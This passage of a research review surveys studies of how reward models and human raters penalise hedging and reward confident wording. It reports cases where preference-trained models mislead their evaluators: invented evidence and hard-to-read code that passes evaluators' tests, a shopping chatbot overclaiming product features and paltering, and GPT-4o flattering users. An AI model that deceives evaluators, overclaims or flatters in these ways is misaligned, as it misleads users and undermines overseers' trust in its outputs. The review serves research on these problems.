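*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early audit of human raters. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, a list partly inspired by Grice's maxims, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and distortions of the source material lowered it much less.

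Raters' error marks depended on their general impression of the answer. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong prompt. These should have lost marks for relevance but not for accuracy, because the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters marked them down for accuracy too. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether an answer is bad and then find errors to match.

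To vary assertiveness, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to respond authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers judged the responses, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors by more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Even after the researchers excluded refusals, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

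Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or better answers may sound more assertive; the study doesn't establish which. Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models differ in many ways besides their preference training.

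### Plain statements, strengtheners and weakeners

A reward model can penalise hedges far more heavily than the people whose choices it was trained on. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with weakeners such as "I think it's" −1.86. With the gap between plain statements and weakeners, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the plain statement would win more than 99% of comparisons.

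The paper describes the scored replies as markers alone, apparently with no city after them, so the reward model may have scored them lower because the sentences were unfinished. That would not explain why replies with strengtheners scored 2.68 points higher than replies with weakeners, since both were equally unfinished.

Zhou and colleagues also counted markers in four preference datasets behind this reward model. Raters apparently disliked expressions of doubt but didn't favor expressions of certainty over plain text. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), and texts with strengtheners lost to plain texts more often than they won.

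If a 9% difference means about 54 wins against 46, it corresponds to a score gap of roughly 0.2, compared with nearly 6 in the capital-city test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a rater judging a long answer weighs a single "perhaps" along with everything else they notice, while the capital-city test removes those other features. The datasets also cannot show that raters were reacting to the hedges. Writers may hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have contained worse answers.

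Users treat plain statements as confident ones. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw hard questions about capitals with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain opening, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a weakener. So a reward model that scores plain statements above hedged ones encourages wording that users take as confident, even if it never rewards strengtheners.

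Hedges also helped another group of participants, who gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the agent used weakeners only for its wrong answers and strengtheners only for its right ones, these participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. A rater who labels a preference dataset loses nothing by believing a wrong answer, which may be part of why hedged texts did worse in those datasets.

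Consistent with this, GPT-3 and Llama 2 versions trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models did the reverse. A GPT-3 version with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF also produced more weakeners, which suggests that the change in that family came from RLHF.

### Numerical confidence and a repair

Adding a confidence score to an unchanged answer is a cleaner way to hold the content fixed. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this by appending a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. They compared two copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. They tested ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. Both models consistently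 scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. One, PPO-M, briefly retrains the reward model on two copies of each answer in a pair, so that the chosen answer *y*_c and the rejected answer *y*_r each appear once with high confidence and once with low. It minimises

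$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,\text{high}) - R(y_c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,\text{low}) - R(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

where *R* is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. This teaches the reward model to score high confidence above low on chosen answers and to do the opposite on rejected ones.

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence *s* (on a scale from 0 to 1), obtains a score *r̂* for the bare answer, and compares this with a running average *r̄* of recent scores:

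$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores one point above the average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If an answer scores one point below the average, full confidence subtracts a point and zero confidence adds one.

Both repairs reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When Llama 3 8B answered CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without showing its reasoning, its error was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at 76 to 77%. The repairs helped much less on grade-school maths problems, where the model, again without showing its reasoning, got only about one answer in ten right. Its error fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with PPO-M and 0.80 with PPO-C, so it still expressed near certainty in answers that were mostly wrong.

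PPO-M relies on the raters' choices and PPO-C on the reward model's score, and neither uses correct answers. If raters choose an assertive falsehood, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it. Where correct answers are known, rewards that compare stated confidence with them avoid this problem.

### Hedged answers in a 2026 audit

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline but start from different pre-trained models, and the Llama-based one led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined, which uses the older DeBERTa architecture.

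The researchers worded each answer both plainly ("The answer is ...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). They argue that a reward model with some ability at the task should score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

The table below gives the percentage of comparisons in which a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer without the hedge. Each cell lists the original reward model's figure first, then the figure after a correction.

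| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (school maths) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (factual questions) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7 → 60.2 | 2.4 → 47.1 | 8.3 → 76.0 | 10.0 → 55.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3 → 65.8 | 6.1 → 69.7 | 23.9 → 59.7 | 16.8 → 60.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8 → 52.1 | 2.9 → 82.9 | 6.0 → 49.6 | 10.3 → 54.2 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6 → 57.2 | 28.3 → 80.4 | 62.6 → 76.6 | 8.5 → 64.1 |
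| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.7 → 46.0 | 37.6 → 48.9 | 31.2 → 43.6 | 38.9 → 46.7 |

Before the correction, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than its hedged version in 19 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. According to the paper's text, this held for every model, but the detailed results contain one exception: on PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute's model usually scored the hedged version higher. Right-or-wrong scoring already rewards guessing, and a penalty on hedges also rewards stating the guess as fact.

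The other comparison sets a hedged right answer against a plain wrong one:

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 26.5 → 68.1 | 46.3 → 73.0 | 66.8 → 81.1 | 43.0 → 66.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 47.1 → 78.1 | 55.6 → 79.9 | 62.8 → 73.5 | 46.7 → 65.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 25.4 → 58.6 | 30.9 → 78.2 | 24.4 → 46.8 | 31.7 → 54.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 35.1 → 68.2 | 56.8 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 80.9 | 38.6 → 67.7 |
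| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 32.0 → 50.8 | 46.0 → 50.5 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 42.3 → 48.8 |

In 15 of the 20 cells, the original model scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one more often than not. Some of these errors aren't due to hedging. The DeBERTa model, for instance, picks the right answer only about half the time even when neither answer is hedged. The drop in accuracy when a hedge is added to the right answer is therefore a better measure of the penalty for hedging. It averaged 9 percentage points for DeBERTa, 23 for both the Allen Institute's model and the larger Qwen model, 27 for Skywork's Llama model and 31 for the small Qwen model.

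The correction works inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal activations over hedged answers, do the same for plain answers, and take the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction *p* that represents hedging. They then remove the component of each activation *h* along that direction before the model computes its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The change needs no retraining, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The average hedge penalty shrank to less than 2 points for every model, and for two of them it became a small bonus.

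A blanket bonus for hedging could have produced similar improvements in both tables, so the corrected scores need to be compared between questions the reward model ranked correctly and questions it ranked wrongly. On MMLU questions that Skywork's Llama model ranked correctly, it originally scored the plain right answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions it ranked wrongly, it did so 98.6% of the time. After the correction, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so hedging the right answer now tended to lower its score on the questions the model ranked correctly and raise it on the others. The other models show the same pattern on average, though not on every dataset.

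The same method can also remove useful information. In a separate test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether a reward model gave higher scores to higher labels on questions it could answer correctly. Skywork's Llama model did so somewhat, with a correlation of 0.35. Correcting for these labels at full strength cut that correlation to 0.13, but raised the larger Qwen model's from 0.18 to 0.39.

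All the hedging results depend on one stock phrase. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42" is an odd reply to a school maths problem, and reward models may score it lower for that reason. Consistent with this, hedged wrong answers did worst on maths for all five models. Hedging only the doubtful step of a solution might do better.

A hedge on a right answer may also deserve some penalty. A speaker who has checked the sum but sounds unsure understates the evidence, and the researchers themselves rank hedged right answers below unhedged ones. Correctness alone does not determine how much confidence is appropriate, because that depends on the speaker's evidence, which is not available to the reward model. But it is hard to defend a score that puts an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one.

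Win rates are little help in predicting how strongly a penalty on hedging would affect training. A reward model that scored every hedged answer a hundredth of a point lower would produce a win rate of zero in the first table, but so small a gap would hardly affect the model being trained. The drops in accuracy are better evidence of a sizeable penalty, because a hedge can reverse a ranking only if it lowers the score by more than the right answer raises it.

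### Length, format and agreement

Developers' attempts to remove a bias towards long answers may have reversed it in some settings. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct answers to maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The older DeBERTa model scored the original answers above wrong ones 49.5% of the time and the expanded answers above wrong ones 83.7% of the time. All four newer models did worse on the expanded answers, and the Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Yet these newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, so they may penalise padding more than length itself. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models directly on human choices, and the resulting models favoured longer and more complex answers even where that was inappropriate. Their evidence on formatting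 is less clear. In one of their two datasets, formatting differences were especially common among pairs of answers that the reward models ranked poorly even after training on them.

The bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to correct than those involving hedging or length. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an internal direction for agreement reduced this error in some cases, but often made the models less likely to favour a user's correct suggestions.

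### Raters' choices and pre-training

An audit of a finished reward model doesn't show where its biases came from. To investigate this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping samples of two collections of human choices, PRISM and Community. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of the samples and was missing from the other 5. A reward model that ranks a pair correctly only after training on it has memorised that choice without learning a rule that covers it.

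They related these results to 84 features of the answers, including 23 dialogue acts and 4 measures of politeness. The analysis explains how reliably a reward model reproduces the raters' choice, not how many points it gives a polite sentence. The main findings concern features other than politeness. The reward models generalised easily to new pairs in which raters had chosen the answer that complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which raters had chosen a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers and comments by the model on its own answer showed a similar pattern. The reward models also tended to memorise pairs in which raters had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word.

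A reward model could score an agent's admission that it skipped four files too low because it resembles a disclaimer, even if raters had valued such admissions in the training data. This is an inference from chat data, and the associations found in the analysis may not be causal. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

Other biases predate the raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. The models scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The paper also cites an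 earlier comparison of two reward models with the same developer and preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families on identical data and report that the difference was "surprisingly durable".

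They did not test hedges or stated confidence, so their result does not show that the penalty on weakeners comes from pre-training. It does undermine arguments that infer raters' tastes directly from a reward model's scores. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different starting models, so comparing them gives a rough check for hedges. On MMLU, a hedged right answer beat a plain wrong one 31% of the time with the small Qwen model, 56% with the larger Qwen model and 46% with Llama. The starting model therefore seems to affect how large the penalty is, although model size and family vary together here. But on every dataset, all three models usually scored a hedged wrong answer below a plain one, which suggests that the shared training also contributed.

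The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more weakeners than strengtheners, which is a further reason to doubt that pre-training alone explains the scores. If reward models simply inherited this tendency, we would expect weakeners to score better than they do. This is weak evidence, since a model's writing habits need not determine the scores it gives after reward training.

### Indirect answers, missing actions and commercial graders

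None of these audits tests whether a grader penalises misplaced indirectness. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" states doubt openly. The politeness and dialogue-act labels in Verhoeven and colleagues come closer, but politeness and indirectness can occur without each other. A suitable test would tell the grader who the listener is and compare its scores for "Last night's backup failed" and for a hint about the failure that a close colleague would understand but a stranger would not. A grader sensitive to appropriateness would penalise the hint more heavily when the listener is a stranger.

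The audits do not cover unreported actions either, because none of their graders saw a log of what an agent had done.

The graders that companies now use may also behave differently. The reward models in the hedging and confidence tests above are open and have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A commercial developer may use a larger model, an AI judge whose rubric rewards admissions of doubt, or raters told to look for overclaims. Even among open models, the penalty for hedging varied widely, and the Allen Institute's model reversed it on one dataset. Some commercial graders plausibly penalise hedges too, but we cannot tell from these audits by how much. Fein and colleagues also did not examine how far a chat model picks up such biases when it trains on these scores. That depends on the model's starting point and the training algorithm as well as on the reward model.

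## How models change after training on human preferences

Researchers measure how much a grader's biases change a model by training the model on a preference signal and comparing its behaviour before and after. They have studied wrong answers that readers have to catch, shopping advice, and conversations in which the model should ask a question before answering.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

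In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare people's judgments with the correct answers. In QuALITY, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, an average of 34. The starting models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on each task.

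For QuALITY, the researchers ran the training twice with different reward models. The task-specific one learned from human judgements of answers and arguments on QuALITY questions, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. APPS had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them with an automated grader that rewarded programs for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The grader correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as the evaluators correlated with each other (0.63).

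The final evaluation used human judges. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For APPS, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
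|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in outputs accepted, right or wrong | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The paper's abstract reports that false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The first row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so failing on different questions cannot explain why the trained model looked more convincing. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

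The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes when judging the trained model's output.

On QuALITY, both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. In one case it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

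On APPS, the trained model's faulty programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on tests. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but its clear structure let evaluators find the error easily. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full suite but every test the evaluators wrote.

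As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the effect comes from what the grader can't see, not from reinforcement learning alone.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious criticisms of the QuALITY result. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The model in training received only the opening of each story because the code cut off the rest. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged about 86–88% of them insufficient. The model therefore usually lacked the information to determine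 the right answer, and the reward model could not check its answer against the story. In their own runs of the original code, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They conclude that the original effects are probably much inflated, but accept that the underlying risk is plausible.

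The critics did not repeat the human study after the repair, so we don't know whether evaluators would find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing. They also ran a version that withheld the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared even though the text was still missing. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text entirely explains the hacking. Their definition is also stricter than Wen and colleagues' claim, which requires only that approval rise without a matching gain in correctness.

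The critics found a milder version of the problem in APPS. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not retrain a model on this task, so the APPS result stands, but the cause of the unreadable programs is uncertain.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the flaws in the reward models as deliberate, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text. The paper doesn't mention this choice. The QuALITY result is therefore a weak measurement of ordinary RLHF, but it is more useful as a test of what happens when the grader lacks the evidence, the situation that Lang and colleagues analysed. A rater who reads an agent's final report without its log is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. The agent, however, differs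 from the QuALITY model, because the agent's context shows which files it opened, while the QuALITY model usually lacked the facts and had to pick an answer anyway.

### A shop assistant that knows the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that did have the facts. A chatbot advised a customer choosing between three products. The customer saw only the prices, while the chatbot also had a list of features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the feature the customer had asked for was listed as present, absent or not specified. An AI judge then recorded what the chatbot told the customer.

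The trained models came from *RLHS*, in which Llama 3.1 70B played a satisfied or dissatisfied customer and chose between pairs of conversations. Both papers call this RLHF, although an AI model replaced the human raters. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B before and after the training.

| The chatbot's information | It claimed the feature was present | It said this was unknown | It claimed the feature was absent |
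|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three rows, the chatbot's claims matched its information 71% of the time before training and 44% after. Llama 2 7B changed similarly. Most of the new mismatches were overclaims. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

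In *RLHS*, when the simulated customer rated the conversation only after learning how the purchase had turned out, the same kind of training made the chatbot more truthful and left customers better off. The harm in the original runs therefore seems to come from rating the conversation too early. Overclaims are also especially likely to be rewarded in a shop, because good news pleases the customer immediately. The same models changed much less on other tasks.

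### Does the Bullshit Index measure indifference?

Like DeVilling, Liang and colleagues start from Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, but they try to measure the indifference to truth with a Bullshit Index. For each statement, they ask the model directly whether it is true and take the probability of its answer as its belief, *p*. They then record whether the model asserted the statement to the user, with *y* = 1 if it did and 0 if not. The index is

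$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An honest model's claims follow its beliefs, so *r* is near 1 and the index near 0. A model that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes, like Frankfurt's liar, has *r* near −1, and its index is also near 0. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

After the shopping training, the index rose by about 0.285. Liang and colleagues also report that the model's answers to the direct questions remained better than its claims to customers. This makes it unlikely that training simply left the model confused about the products.

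Still, the index measures only how loosely claims follow beliefs, which can have causes other than indifference. Suppose half the products have a feature and half lack it. One assistant checks every product, tells the truth about all those that have the feature, and deliberately lies about half of those that don't. Another checks only half the time and reports what it finds, and otherwise just says yes. Both say yes about every product with the feature and about half of those without it, so *r* is 0.58 and the index is 0.42 for both, even though the first is a liar in Frankfurt's sense and the second is a bullshitter.

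The index is also unreliable when one kind of answer dominates. Liang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in scenarios where the product always had a drawback, and recorded whether the model disclosed it. Both models scored above 0.95. A perfectly honest model would disclose every drawback, so *y* would never vary and the correlation would be undefined. The correlations printed beside these scores also do not fit the formula, unless they are ten times too large. The scores are therefore poor evidence that these two models are indifferent to the truth.

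Calling *p* a belief is also problematic because *p* comes from the first token of the answer to a separate question. The paper acknowledges that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

### Misleading without a false statement

Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge, o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading text. Empty rhetoric sounds good but has no substance. Paltering misleads with true but selective statements. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. In the shopping setting, all four became more frequent after training, with paltering up 57.8%, unverified claims 55.6%, empty rhetoric 39.8% and weasel words 26.8%. These figures appear to be percentage points.

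The increases were only 8 to 10% on BullshitEval, a broader set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants recommend products or give advice, and 4 to 10% on political questions. The models had not trained on either task, so the behavior carried over to new subjects, but much more weakly.

One example shows how a hedge can mislead. A customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the chatbot correctly recommended one at $302. Afterwards, it recommended one at $268, with no filter type specified, as the "cheapest option that may meet your requirement". The word "may" makes this literally true, but a customer who has asked for a HEPA filter will wrongly assume that the chatbot has some reason to recommend this model.

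Training made weasel words more common, although the reward models in earlier audits penalised hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure". That phrase warns the listener, while "may meet your requirement" keeps up the customer's hopes and protects the speaker from having said anything false. A preference signal could easily penalise the first and reward the second, which might explain the increase, but neither study tested this.

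Paltering also seems to have done the most harm after training. In a regression on the outcomes of customers' choices, scored from −1 to 1, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Weasel words no longer had a clear effect after training.

These categories are hard to apply. In one check, 1,200 participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.03 for weasel words, 0.11 for paltering and 0.18 for each of the others. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. In a second check, people who had read the judge's reasoning usually accepted its verdict, but the researchers acknowledge that the reasoning probably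 swayed them.

Agreement on paltering may be low because participants read only the user's question and the assistant's reply. Without the information that the assistant held back, they could not reliably recognise a misleading omission. The table's figures on false claims are much more reliable, because they come from comparing the chatbot's statements with a known list of features.

### Questions and acknowledgements

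A model can also fail its listener by answering before it has understood the request. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three grounding acts:

- A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a teacher asks a student who says she leads her class, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up asks for more information about something already understood, such as how a person feels about a new job.
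- An acknowledgement is a message whose only purpose is to show understanding.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the conversation so far and asked it to write the next message. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the human messages by hand, with good agreement (0.72). GPT-4 labelled the rest, and matched the hand labels well when given examples.

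On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. People asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves to isolate the effect of preference training, saving ten versions during each stage. The table gives the results for emotional support. Agreement (Cohen's κ) measures how closely the placement of a grounding act matches the original supporter's, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The agreement figures in the "People" column come from asking other people to write the same messages.

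| | People | Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups, share of messages | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Follow-ups, agreement | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgements, share of messages | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Acknowledgements, agreement | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifications, share of messages | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Clarifications, agreement | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

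Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning, but it fell for all three acts as DPO progressed, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 across the ten versions. In Mistral, follow-ups became rarer, but acknowledgements and clarifications became more common and appeared in less suitable places, so the paper's conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts is only partly right for this model. The differences between the two final models are also small compared with their margins of error, and the ten versions are not independent observations because they come from one training run.

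The Mistral preferences came from a synthetic dataset, but Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. In those models, the frequency of grounding acts fell by an average of 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO, while agreement with the supporter fell by about 40% with either method. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence that models time grounding acts less well after training than that they use fewer of them. Agreement with one supporter is an imperfect standard, though, because other people matched that supporter only moderately well.

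Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. When instructed this way, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, 1.5 times as often as people did. Its agreement with people on when to ask them roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, but its timing of clarifications was worse than random.

A follow-up by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations, including some with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants were three times less likely than people to initiate a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early grounding failures also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. The gap therefore also appears when models are not asked to play a therapist, but logs from finished products cannot show how much of it comes from preference training.

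### Why a single rating counts against a question

In the dataset used to train Mistral, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones. The rejected answers may have had other faults, but ratings of single replies are also likely to disfavour questions.

Suppose 100 users ask an agent to clean up some old log files. Sixty want the files compressed and forty want them moved to an archive. Each user compares two first replies, one that compresses the files immediately and one that asks which option the user wants. The sixty who wanted compression will probably prefer the first reply, because it has already done what they wanted. Even if the other forty all prefer the question, 60 of the 100 comparisons favor compressing the files, and the reward model learns to score the question lower.

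The result reverses over two turns. If a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the extra turn subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing only 0.6. If 95 of the 100 users wanted compression, guessing would be worth 0.95, which is more than asking. A good preference signal has to distinguish these cases, and a rating of the first reply can't do so reliably. Ratings from paid annotators may be even less reliable, because annotators often did not write the prompt and may accept any plausible reading of it.

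Training can teach models to ask questions when the reward takes account of what happens next. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a model question a simulated user whose background it could not see. Another model, which could see the background, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers kept the conversations whose questions made that answer most probable and fine-tuned the first model on them. After two rounds, the fine-tuned model's answers beat those of the starting model on 72% of tasks.

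Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, kept preference training but based the preferences on later turns in the conversation. They simulated users' replies to a clarifying question and judged the question by the answers that followed those replies. A question that cleared up a real ambiguity could then be preferred to an immediate guess.

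Both results suggest that the bias against questions comes from the point in the conversation where rating stops, and that developers can correct it while still using learned rewards. But simulated users reply patiently and know what they want. It is harder to teach a model to judge whether a question is worth a real person's time. A model that asks too few questions may still understand conversation well, since preference training can raise scores on tests of pragmatic understanding.

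### Flattery in GPT-4o

Commercial developers also train on ratings from their own users. Chandna and colleagues distinguish this from training on annotators' choices, and accept that optimising for user feedback has already created incentives to mislead in production systems. In a well-known case of trouble with user ratings, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

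OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the flattery worse in some cases.

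This account makes it likely that user ratings contributed, but does not show how much. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings. Flattery had already appeared in models trained on preferences. The reward models that Fein and colleagues audited also favoured users' wrong suggestions.

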